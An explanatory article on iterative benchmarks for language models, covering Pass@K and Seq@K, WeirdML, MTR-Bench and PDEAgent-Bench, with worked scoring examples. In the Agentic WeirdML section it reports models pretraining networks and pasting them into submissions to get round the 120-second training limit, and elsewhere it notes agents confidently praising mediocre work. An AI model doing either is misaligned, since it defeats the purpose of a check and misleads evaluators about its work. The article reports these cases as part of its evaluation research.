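# Iterative benchmarks for language models: how they measure agent-like problem solving, and what their score trends show

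## What makes a benchmark iterative

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's output. In many benchmarks, the model answers each question once and is scored on that answer. In an iterative benchmark, the model submits an answer or takes an action, receives information about the result, and may try again before the final score. That score depends partly on what the model can do without feedback and partly on how it uses the feedback.

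Such tests matter more now that developers use language models as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. A coding agent, for instance, edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools "in a multi-turn feedback loop" to solve problems such as debugging software. A benchmark that allows one answer per task gives little direct evidence of how well a model works in such a loop.

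### One coding task, run three ways

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One problem is to write a Python function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the correct result is 12, the sum of 5 and 7. Each problem comes with unit tests, small programs that call the function on particular inputs and compare its output with the correct one.

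The model reads the description and writes the function once, and the tests then pass or fail. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, had a 17% chance of passing on this problem.

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K independent attempts, made without feedback, succeeds. For K = 5, the researchers send the model the same description five times, and the model answers each time without access to its other answers. The task counts as a success if any of the five passes. If each answer has a 17% chance of passing, at least one of five will pass about 61% of the time, even though the model has no more information for the fifth answer than for the first. Repetition helps much less on hard problems. Codex had a 0.5% chance on another HumanEval problem, and five independent answers raise that only to about 2.5%.

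*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the chance of success within K successive attempts, with feedback after each failure. In its coding experiments, the model gets up to five attempts. After each failure it sees one or two of the failed tests, with the function call, the expected result and the actual result for each. It is also instructed to fix the general logic without hard-coding those cases. Suppose the first version of the odd-number function counts positions from one. On the list 2, 5, 9, 4 it returns 5, but the correct result is 9. A model that can work out the wrong assumption from this output will fix the function on its second attempt.

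Some models fail to use feedback even when it all but contains the answer. Yen and colleagues describe a task about overdrawn bank accounts in which the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. The task description omitted this name by mistake, but the feedback included it. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt and passed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times, mentioned the mismatch in its fourth answer but kept the old name, and failed all five attempts. Yen and colleagues rightly excluded this task and 14 others with the same defect from their main coding comparisons, since a model can pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. The same defect makes the task an unusually clear illustration of how models use feedback.

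The example supplies most of the vocabulary:

- The *verifier* is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeds or what score it gets. Here the unit tests do this.
- An *attempt* is one submission that the verifier scores.
- A *run* is the whole sequence of attempts, actions and feedback on one task, from a fresh start to the end. Five successive answers make one run with five attempts, and five independent answers make five runs with one attempt each.
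- *Feedback* is whatever the model learns about the result of an attempt or action before it makes the next one.
- The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies tools, keeps the history and runs the loop. In the coding example it does little more than paste the earlier attempts and their feedback into the next prompt and stop at the first pass.

Terms vary between organisations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses "trial" for a run and "grader" for a verifier. The guide also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, and a verifier that reads only the message can misjudge the outcome. Anthropic also states that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. NAAIMES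 (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes agent evaluations from its guidance on good testing practice because they raise extra problems with the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffold and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed computing environment in which the agent works).

### What "agent-like" covers

According to Yen and colleagues, success in agent benchmarks depends jointly on planning, using tools, tracking state and using feedback. Exploring and deciding when to stop also matter, because an agent often has to find out what its instructions leave out, and nobody tells it when the job is done. The three ways of running the coding task cover these abilities very unevenly.

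| Ability | One answer | Five independent answers | Five successive answers with failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring: acting in order to find something out | No | No | Barely; the failed tests arrive without a request |
| Using feedback: changing the next attempt in light of the last result | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping track of state: knowing what has happened and how things now stand | No | No | A little; the harness supplies the full history |
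| Planning: ordering steps towards a goal | Within the answer | Within each answer | Mostly within each answer |
| Choosing tools | No | No | No |
| Deciding when to stop | No | No | No; the harness stops at the first pass |

The last column is deliberately narrow in scope. Yen and colleagues wanted to isolate the use of feedback, so that a difference between two models would reflect how they revise and not how they navigate an environment. As a result, a good score covers only a small part of an agent's work. The feedback is also better than most agents can expect, because it comes after every failure, is accurate, and reveals some of what the verifier checks. A programmer with a vague bug report has to write a test that exposes the bug before learning anything from it.

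In other iterative benchmarks, the model has to find the information it needs. *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 kinds of puzzle in which the model has to question a program that holds hidden information or controls the other side of a game. In "Find the Impostors", the model names three players at a time, the program replies whether most of them are impostors, and the model must work out everyone's role within a limited number of rounds. A badly chosen trio yields little information, so exploring and planning matter here in a way that they do not in the coding task. In another puzzle, the model has to discover the controls of a maze by moving, and in a third, a password changes by fixed rules after each wrong guess.

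OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest of the 20 models that Li and colleagues tested, averaged 56% on the easy puzzles and 31% on the hard ones. These figures describe models of early 2025 and are now only of historical interest. A more lasting finding is that o3-mini often needed more turns than two rival models on puzzles that all three solved. A model can therefore solve the largest share of puzzles and still explore inefficiently, which a score that counts only solutions doesn't show. MTR-Bench is also limited because the model must phrase its queries in a fixed format, it has no tools to choose from, and the program ends the run at a correct answer or at the turn limit.

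"Iterative" and "agent-like" are different properties. Iteration is part of the test procedure, and benchmark designers can add it to almost any task that has a verifier. How much of agent-like problem solving the benchmark then measures depends on what the procedure leaves for the model to do.

### From repeated sampling to long-running environments

HumanEval was not iterative. Chen and colleagues observed that real programming involves trying approaches and fixing bugs, but they approximated this process by generating many samples and selecting one that passed the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

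Repeated sampling is a weak stand-in for debugging because the model can't use one failed sample to improve the next. It also relies heavily on the verifier to find a correct sample. With 100 samples per problem from a further-trained version of Codex, unit tests could pick out a correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of them.

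Two methods from 2023 restored the feedback. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat the one-step outputs by about 20 percentage points on average, but in mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain to the criticism, because ChatGPT judged that everything looked good in 94% of its own solutions. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. The difficulty was largely in judging whether the work was finished, which the coding protocol makes unnecessary by stopping at the first passing attempt. The habit seems to have persisted. In a later account of harness design, Anthropic engineers report that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a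 human would find it mediocre.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the model write a short reflection after each failed trial and kept the last few reflections in memory for the next one. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, an agent with reflections completed 130 over 12 trials, while the same agent without them stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HumanEval, the method reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. They reported the 91% as a first-attempt score, so their agent debugged its code against tests it had written itself. They reasoned that letting it see the benchmark's own tests would have invalidated the claim to a first-attempt score. Seq@K avoids this problem by defining the score as the chance of success given feedback from the benchmark's tests.

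Self-Refine and Reflexion are methods for improving a model's answers, and they were mostly tested on existing test sets. In 2023 and 2024, new benchmarks made the loop part of the test. MINT tested models over several turns, with tools and with comments in ordinary language. SWE-bench gave agents real problem reports from public software projects and required them to repair the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a vetted subset, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before. The agent usually doesn't see the verifier's results while it works. Its feedback comes from the files it chooses to open and the programs it chooses to run, so a run with dozens of actions may contain only one scored attempt.

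Environments from 2025 and 2026 extended the loop of attempts and feedback further. MTR-Bench hides information from the model. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code and resubmit it after seeing the results. EdgeBench tracks performance over much longer runs, and ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like worlds where it has to discover the rules by acting.

### What a score can stand for

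Each of these benchmarks uses a score to support a claim about an ability. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving word problems, and the metric is exact agreement with the correct number. If the link between phenomenon, task and metric is weak, a high score may be irrelevant to the claim or may mislead.

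Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review gives "agentic capabilities" as an example of a composite ability, meaning one made up of several others, and recommends measuring the parts separately. This is difficult in a broad environment because when an agent fails to repair a program, the final score is the same whether it misread an error message, lost track of its own edits or gave up too early.

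Scores on an iterative benchmark can rise for several reasons, which matters when using them to judge the pace of progress. According to Anthropic's guide, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Models may have become better at using feedback, but the rise could also have come from first answers that need less correction, or from a better harness around a model that has hardly changed.

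The other question is how far a single score from one point in time supports the claim that a system is a competent agent. A model that usually passes within five attempts, when shown the failed tests, can repair short programs once somebody has located the fault. Showing that it would also find the fault unaided in a large project, and recognise when the repair was complete, requires separate evidence.

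## How tasks, feedback and limits are set

WeirdML is an iterative benchmark in which a language model writes programs that learn from unusual data. Its developer, who posts as @htihle, has published a second version with 17 tasks. Published examples include recognising a shape in a cloud of points, reassembling an image from shuffled pieces and predicting the result of a chess game. According to the benchmark's page, *WeirdML*, a standard machine-learning recipe will not be enough to solve these tasks, so a model should have to think about the data.

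### One run, from prompt to score

The task Shapes (Easy) has 1,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples. Each sample is a set of 512 points in a square. Some of the points lie along the outline of a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The shape is always in the centre, with the same size and orientation. The model's program has to learn from the labelled training samples and then name the shape in each test sample. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

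The prompt explains this in words and adds a short example script. The developer reprinted both in a later post, *WeirdML Time Horizons*. The script loads the data, picks a random shape for every test sample and saves the guesses in the required format, which leaves the learning itself to the model. A run then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a complete Python script, usually with PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. At this point it knows the data only from the description.
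2. The harness runs the script in an isolated environment without internet access, on one graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. The script has 120 seconds to load the data, train a network and save its predictions.
3. The harness compares the predictions with the correct labels, which the script never receives. It returns the test accuracy to the model, along with up to 8,000 characters of terminal output. This output contains any error messages and whatever the script printed.
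4. The model revises its script and submits again. Every submission starts from scratch, so the model can't continue training a network from an earlier one.

The model gets five submissions and four rounds of feedback, since the result of the fifth comes too late to use. The run's score is the best test accuracy among the five. If the submissions score 0% (a crashed script), 45%, 71%, 68% and 83%, the run scores 83%. WeirdML averages the runs on each task and then averages the 17 task scores with equal weight.

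Most models get at least five runs on each of the 17 tasks, because results vary widely even for the same model on the same task. The developer gave three expensive models only two runs per task. The first version, which *WeirdML Benchmark* describes, had six tasks, with at least 15 runs each for nearly every model. The second version covers almost three times as many tasks with about the same minimum number of runs (85, compared with 90), but measures each task less precisely. The developer also cut the time limit from 600 seconds to 120, which is one reason not to compare scores directly across the versions.

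### What the two shapes tasks demand

Shapes (Easy) is difficult because the points come in no meaningful order. A simple neural network that reads the 1,024 coordinates as one long list treats each position in the list differently, so it can memorise the training samples and learn almost nothing about shapes. A better program represents the points so that their order makes no difference, for example by dividing the square into small cells and counting the points in each. Because the shape never moves, the network can then learn which cells belong to a star and which to a circle.

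This shortcut fails in Shapes (Hard), where the position, size and orientation of the shape are random. The program has to use the positions of the points relative to one another. It also needs data augmentation, which expands the set of 1,000 training samples with shifted, rotated and resized copies. The developer had already tested models on this version of the problem in *How good are LLMs at doing ML on an unknown dataset*, a forerunner of the benchmark, and found them unreliable and prone to basic mistakes.

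In the first version of WeirdML, OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 98% on the easy task, which was to write a classifier for shapes in a fixed position. It averaged 32%, little better than guessing, on the hard task, where the position varied. GPT-4o averaged 69% and 23%. Later models have solved the easy task, and the best score on the hard one has reached almost 90%.

### From the first submission to the fifth

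The first submission measures what a model can write without feedback. *WeirdML Benchmark* reports that accuracy rose substantially over the next four submissions. Each added less than the one before, but accuracy had not levelled off by the fifth. Between the first and fifth submissions, o1-preview improved steeply and DeepSeek-V3 improved much less.

This curve shows the best score so far, which can't fall. It would rise even for a model that ignored its feedback and wrote five unrelated scripts, because one of the later scripts is likely to beat the first. Crashes make the early rise steeper, because a model whose first script contains a typing error starts at zero and may gain 60 points by fixing one line. For the three models with enough runs to compare, the developer found that more tries accounted for most of the improvement and that feedback added little. Those models date from 2024,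 and the developer expected better models to benefit more from feedback.

### What each design choice costs

Unfamiliar tasks protect a benchmark from memorised solutions. If a task is to classify a well-known set of photographs, a model may reproduce a program that appeared many times in its training data. But nobody knows what a good score on an unfamiliar task would be. WeirdML has no measured human results because its developer had no funds to pay people to attempt the tasks. Its estimates of human working time come from language models. The highest achievable score is also unknown for some tasks. When the first version came out, the developer guessed that 90% or more was possible in predicting chess results. The second version's page reports little progress on that task and suggests that scoring above 80% is very hard.

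The choice between public and hidden tasks involves a similar trade-off. The developer describes the six original tasks in detail but gives only the names of the newer ones. Publishing a task helps outsiders judge what a score means, but it can also give away the solution. For the hardest image-shuffling task, the page for the first version describes an idea that no model had used, which is to reassemble the training images, alter them and cut them up again to produce more training data. A later model's training data may include this page. Hiding tasks avoids this problem, but outsiders then can't check them for mistakes such as the missing function names in Yen and colleagues' coding tasks. Tasks also can't be fully hidden, because testing a company's model requires sending the prompts to that company's servers.

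Graded scores show partial progress. A model that moves from 32% to 60% on Shapes (Hard) has improved, but a benchmark with a 90% pass mark would count both results as failures. An average of graded scores is hard to interpret, though, because the baselines differ between tasks. Always predicting that white wins gives about 50% on the chess task, whereas guessing gives about 20% on the shapes tasks. WeirdML averages the raw accuracies, so an overall score of 50% doesn't mean that the model can do half the work. Pass/fail scores have a clear unit, but the result depends on where the designer sets the pass mark.

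More attempts give the model more opportunity to use feedback, but they also cost more, make lucky successes more likely, and reveal more about the test set. Five attempts were evidently too few for the first version's accuracy curve to level off. A designer would allow more to measure how good the final program can become, but needs only one to measure how well a model plans its first program.

### What the feedback reveals

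The least informative feedback is *binary*, a single yes or no. *Diagnostic* feedback adds evidence about what happened, such as an error message, a failed test or an accuracy figure. A third kind comes from a *critic*, a person or another model that explains what is wrong and may suggest a repair.

In "Find the Impostors", a puzzle from Li and colleagues' MTR-Bench, the model asks about three players at a time and receives only a 1 or a 0. Six players can have up to 64 arrangements of roles, and a well-chosen question at best halves the number still possible, so identifying everyone can take six replies even with ideal questions. The model can make the most of these binary replies by choosing trios that split the possibilities evenly and remembering what each reply ruled out.

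Fixed rules generate all of MTR-Bench's feedback, which makes it exact and repeatable. They also let a program generate new puzzles. Each of the 40 tasks has 30 problems at each of three difficulty levels, for 3,600 in total. Memorised answers don't help with newly generated problems, although a developer could still train a model on the same kind of puzzle. The designers set the difficulty levels by adjusting the puzzles until o3-mini's results on trial problems fell from the easy level to the hard level. The "hard" level therefore partly reflects the weaknesses of one model from early 2025.

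MTR-Bench allows up to 15 turns and scores each puzzle as solved or unsolved. Extra turns helped most when the model was looking for fixed hidden information. They didn't always help in puzzles where the answer changed after each guess or where the model had to discover hidden controls. In these puzzles the model learns little from a reply until it has worked out the rule behind it. o3-mini, the best model overall, solved 20% of the hard puzzles with hidden controls, whereas DeepSeek-R1 solved 33%. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor guide to its value, which also depends on how much interpretation the feedback requires.

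WeirdML's feedback is diagnostic, and the model can influence how informative it is. For example, a script can set aside 100 training samples and print its accuracy on each shape. If the output shows that the network confuses pentagons with circles, it gives the model much more information than the overall test accuracy would. Such a check takes few characters, but the model has to plan it before submitting the script.

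*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) sets stricter limits on what the model is shown. Each of its 645 tasks is to write a program that solves a partial differential equation, the kind of equation that describes how heat spreads or how a fluid flows. The program must run without error, come close enough to a reference solution, and finish in time. The designers based the accuracy and time limits on a solver of their own, which they ran on each task. A submission may generally have up to ten times that solver's error and take up to three times as long. In the setting with feedback, the model submits up to three programs. After each one, it receives error messages or the outcome of the checks, but never the reference solution, since it could then write a program that copied the correct values instead of solving the equation.

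With this feedback, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% on tasks for DOLFINx, a Python library for such equations, and from 19.2% to 26.8% on tasks for deal.II, a C++ library. Many of the repairs concerned crashes, wrong output formats and misuse of the library. The feedback was less useful when the model had chosen an unsuitable numerical method, since "error too large" doesn't indicate which method to use instead. The model had three attempts with feedback and only one without, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

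PDEAgent-Bench also illustrates that models with similar pass rates can differ in accuracy. On a single attempt with DOLFINx, Opus 4.7 passed 47.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 46.0%, but GPT-5.4's passing programs had about ten times the average error of Opus 4.7's. The two models passed different sets of tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that more of GPT-5.4's solutions barely met the accuracy requirement. When the designers varied the tolerance from twice to 100 times the yardstick's error, the pass rates changed but the order of the three best models didn't.

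A critic can give feedback on qualities that exact rules can't capture, such as whether an explanation is clear, but the score then depends on the critic as well as on the model under test. A lenient critic, such as ChatGPT judging its own mathematics in the Self-Refine experiments, points out almost nothing for the model to correct. If a more capable critic identifies the fault and proposes the fix, a successful second attempt may show only that the model can follow instructions.

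| | WeirdML | MTR-Bench | PDEAgent-Bench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a program that learns from unusual data | Solve a puzzle by making queries or moves | Write a program that solves an equation |
| Limit | 5 submissions | 15 turns | 3 submissions |
| Feedback | Test accuracy and terminal output | A reply that follows fixed rules | Error messages or the outcome of the checks |
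| What the model never sees | The test labels | The puzzle's hidden information | The reference solution |
| Score | Best accuracy in the run | Solved or unsolved | Passes every check or fails |

### The best of five scores on one test set

WeirdML measures accuracy on the test set after each of five submissions and reports the highest figure. The highest of several imperfect measurements tends to be too high, and for a task like Shapes (Easy) one can calculate by how much.

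Suppose a program has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that it would be right about 70% of an unlimited supply of similar samples. A test set of 1,000 items will usually give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which is the typical size of this difference, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

Suppose a model submits five programs, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and their measurement errors are independent and roughly normally distributed. The largest of five such errors is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore average about 71.7%, which is 1.163 × 1.45, or about 1.7 points, above the true accuracy of every program.

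In WeirdML, however, all five programs are tested on the same 1,000 samples. If many of those samples have unclear outlines, all five scores will be too low, and an easy set will raise all five. Picking the highest score therefore inflates the result only through luck that differs between submissions. If ρ is the correlation between the measurement errors of any two submissions, the average excess shrinks to 1.7 × √(1 − ρ) points. That is about 1.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.8 at 0.75. If all five programs get the same items right, the excess disappears.

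Training also introduces chance, because a network usually starts from random values and sees the training samples in random order. The same script can therefore produce a better network on one run than on another. Suppose that this makes the true accuracy vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5. Scores then vary between submissions with a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.5 × 1.45²), or about 3.2 points. On average, the best of five scores is about 3.7 points above 70%.

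About 3.3 of the 3.7 points in this larger gain reflect a network that came out better and would also do better on new samples. Only about 0.4 points come from luck with the test items. But anyone who ran the winning script again should expect about 70%, because the good result came partly from one lucky training run. The 3.3 points are therefore an error in a claim about how good the model's script is, but not in a claim about the best network the model produced.

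Averaging over runs and tasks doesn't remove the excess, because the best-of-five rule biases every run's score upward. The calculation assumes five equally good submissions, which is close to the case where luck with the test items inflates the score most. If one program is truly ten points better than the rest, it will almost always win, and its score will hardly be inflated. The excess is also smaller when accuracy is near 100%. At a true accuracy of 98%, five equally good and independent submissions would produce an average excess of only about 0.5 points.

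An excess of one or two points matters little when the gap between models is large, as in the first version of WeirdML, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 51% and GPT-4o mini 24%. It matters more for close results, such as the two-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, although part of this effect cancels out because the rule raises both scores.

The rule can also change the order of two models when one is more erratic. If one model's submissions all have an accuracy of 70%, and another's average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second model's best of five will average almost 72%. It will then rank higher, even though its typical submission is 10 points worse. That ranking is reasonable if users can try five programs and keep the best one, but misleading if they will use the first program they get.

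Designers can keep luck on particular test items from inflating the score by splitting the test data. After each submission, the model would receive its accuracy on one part, which the harness would also use to choose the best program. The reported score would come from the other part. This needs more data, or leaves fewer items for each measurement. WeirdML doesn't split its test data this way, so it makes sense to read its scores as the best result observed within five tries.

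### What WeirdML leaves out

In regular WeirdML, a model can't open the data before it submits. It can submit a script that prints some samples, but that uses one of its five submissions. Writing a script is its only available action, so it has no tools to choose from. The harness gives it the results of earlier submissions, but no files or trained networks carry over. A data scientist has to choose which program to hand in without seeing the answers, whereas in WeirdML the scoring rule picks the best one afterwards.

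The developer measured the effect of some of these omissions in *Agentic WeirdML*, a variant with the same 17 tasks and limit of five scored submissions. In this variant, a coding agent can examine the training data, run experiments on a graphics processor and keep files in its working environment before it submits. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, compared with its best score of 76.4% on the regular benchmark. GPT-5.5's score rose from 84.9% to 88.3%. Each model had only two runs per task, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

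The agents rarely beat the best score that any model had reached on a task in the regular benchmark, but they came close to it much more consistently. This suggests that exploration mainly helped them avoid bad runs, and it makes the regular score a poor guide to what a model can do when it is free to experiment. The gap between the two models fell from 8.5 points to less than half a point when they had that freedom.

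The working environment also changed what the time limit measured. In the regular benchmark, a script has to train its network within 120 seconds. In some runs in the working environment, both models trained a network in advance, converted it into a long text string and pasted the string into the script they submitted, so the script needed its 120 seconds only to make predictions. Opus 4.7 did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. The developer let the results stand because the rules allowed it and the effect on the scores was unclear.

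## Scoring repeated attempts, and separating luck from use of feedback

A best-so-far score can rise even when a model ignores its feedback. To measure how much the feedback contributed, researchers need to compare that score with the same model's score after the same number of attempts without feedback. When the verifier returns a pass or a fail, Pass@K is the score without feedback and Seq@K is the score with it.

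### The two formulas

Yen and colleagues define both measures for a benchmark of N tasks:

Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[maxₜ Vᵢ(Yₜ)], with Yₜ ~ π(· | xᵢ)

Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[maxₜ Vᵢ(Yₜ)], with Yₜ ~ π(· | xᵢ, Hₜ₋₁)

- N is the number of tasks, i stands for one of them, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
- xᵢ is the prompt for task i.
- t numbers the attempts from 1 to K, and Yₜ is the model's answer at attempt t.
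- Vᵢ is the verifier for task i. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so maxₜ Vᵢ(Yₜ) equals 1 if at least one of the K attempts passes.
- π is the model's probability distribution over possible answers, given the text to the right of the bar. The sign ~ means that the answer is a random draw from that distribution.
- Hₜ₋₁ is the history before attempt t: every earlier answer, with the feedback on it. It is empty before the first attempt.
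- E is the average over the randomness in the model's answers.

The two formulas differ only in the history. Stopping a Seq@K run at the first passing attempt doesn't affect the result, because the maximum is already 1.

If each independent attempt at a single task succeeds with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so Pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With feedback, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. If qₜ is the chance that attempt t succeeds after t − 1 failures and the feedback on them, Seq@K is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_K). Feedback helps when it raises the later q values above p, but they can also fall below p, for instance when a model sees its failed answer and repeats it.

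Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate Pass@K from samples. Chen and colleagues generate n independent samples, where n is at least K, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that K samples picked from the n would all be failures. With ten samples, three of them correct, and K = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 83.2%, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut comes out too low on average.

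The estimator is valid only if the samples are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the misuse of setting n to the number of test cases for one submission, since ten tests of one program are not ten attempts. The estimator can't be used for Seq@K either, because the answers in a run aren't interchangeable: the fourth depends on the first three. Each run gives one success or failure for a given K, so a precise Seq@K score requires many tasks or many runs.

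### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard. Model A succeeds on 30% of its attempts and ignores feedback. Model B succeeds on 20% of its first attempts, but feedback raises its chance to 45% on each revision.

| Attempts allowed | Model A, with or without feedback | Model B, without feedback | Model B, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
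| 2 | 51% | 36% | 56% |
| 3 | 66% | 49% | 76% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 93% |

Model A leads on Pass@5, 83% to 67%. Model B leads on Seq@5, 93% to 83%, and is already ahead after one revision. Model A's score rises by 53 points between its first and fifth attempts, entirely because of repetition. Model B's score rises by 73 points with feedback. Repetition alone would have raised it by 47 points, so feedback added about 26.

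Pass@5 also depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest, it averages 30% on first attempts and its Pass@5 is 49%. If it had a 30% chance on every task, its Pass@5 would be 83%. In the first case, most of the tasks still unsolved after a few rounds are ones the model can't do. Small gains on later attempts may therefore reflect which tasks remain rather than a failure to use feedback.

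Because tasks differ in difficulty, two models can also swap ranks when given more attempts, even without feedback. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case with three tasks. One model has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another has 5%, 10% and 25%. On a single sample, the first model leads by 53% to 13%. With 20 independent samples per task, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first still almost never solves the hardest task. A change in ranking between Pass@1 and Seq@5 is therefore not evidence that a model uses feedback better. The fair comparison is between Pass@5 and Seq@5.

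Methods given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of compute, because a revision prompt contains all the earlier attempts and writing the feedback may require more model calls. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at equal sample budgets, with each model criticising and repairing its own code. Repair was not always better than drawing fresh samples, and it did worst at small budgets. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) similarly found that feedback a language agent wrote for itself helped little more than asking it to try again, although the strongest outside teachers produced much larger gains. Some of the improvement over several turns came from resampling, corrected formatting or extra computation, so the paper recommends a repeated-attempt baseline. EdgeBench applies the same idea to much longer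 runs by comparing continuous work with restarts.

Both measures count a task as solved after a single success, so neither shows how reliably a model would succeed over many runs of the same task.

### Sixteen models with and without feedback

Yen and colleagues published the Seq@K study in October 2026. It covers 16 models and seven benchmark variants, although no benchmark includes all the models. Two variants, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, are short programming tasks with executable tests. For the other five, a language model grades the answers against written criteria. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows complex instructions, HealthBench contains medical questions, and ResearchRubrics contains research questions. The last two, from CLBench, test reasoning in specialist domains (DKR) and applying systems of rules (RSA).

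The study compares binary feedback, raw verifier feedback (the failed tests or the verdict on each criterion) and critiques from a language model. The researchers vary whether this model is given the grading criteria and whether its critiques are instructions ("directive") or leading questions ("socratic").

The coding results separate these effects most clearly, because the tests are exact and each figure averages three runs. On the 40 usable HumanEval Pro tasks, the success rates within five attempts were:

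| Model | Independent attempts (Pass@5) | Binary feedback (Seq@5) | Failed tests shown (Seq@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash comes last without feedback and second when it is given the failed tests, much like Model B in the example. The gap between the best and worst model grows from 10.8 to 51.7 points. In the middle column, Sonnet 4.6 gains 26 points from being told only that its code had failed. Yen and colleagues suggest that it could infer the reason. Qwen3 Coder Flash gains nothing from the same information.

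The last column may exaggerate how well the models debug. Sonnet 4.6 failed almost two thirds of these short tasks in five independent attempts, then passed nearly all of them once it saw examples of the expected output. Some task descriptions may leave out a detail that the tests reveal, in which case the feedback completes the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the tasks they kept may still have defects. Missing details can't explain Sonnet's gain from binary feedback, which adds no detail about the task.

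On AdvancedIF, the gap between the best and worst of seven models shrank from 33.3 points under Pass@5 to 6.7 under Seq@5. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place at 50% to a tie for first at 100%. Yen and colleagues conclude that suitable feedback can make the choice of model less important. The models also had little room left to differ, since all seven scored between 93% and 100% under Seq@5. The remaining gap amounts to two of the 30 tasks, and a harder set might well separate the models again.

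These comparisons use few tasks, and a score near 50% on 30 tasks has a standard error of about nine points. On AdvancedIF, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 43% of its first attempts in the independent condition and 57% in the sequential one, before it had received any feedback. The prompts differed only in a note about the attempts, so most of this difference is probably due to chance. The 95% interval for the widening of the gap on HumanEval Pro is 12.5 to 52.5 points, and the interval for its narrowing on AdvancedIF is 3.3 to 43.3 points. On MBPP Pro, the gap grew from 18.5 to 31.1 points, but the interval for that change includes zero.

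The researchers also tested whether Seq@K helps someone choose a model for work with feedback. They picked the best of the four coding models on ten tasks, then measured its Seq@5 on different tasks. On HumanEval Pro, models picked by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average, compared with 96.8% for those picked by Seq@3. Selecting by Seq@3 also cost less, about $0.81 against $1.02, because runs that succeeded early stopped early. On MBPP Pro, selecting by Seq@3 gave a gain of 8 points. The advantage is unsurprising because Seq@3 also tests models with feedback, but its size is useful to know.

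### Whether feedback use is a separate ability

Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of +0.68, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Much of this agreement comes from the first attempt, which is nearly the same under both procedures. When Yen and colleagues compared only the gains from attempts two to five, the correlation was −0.08. They conclude that Seq@K measures a different capability from Pass@K.

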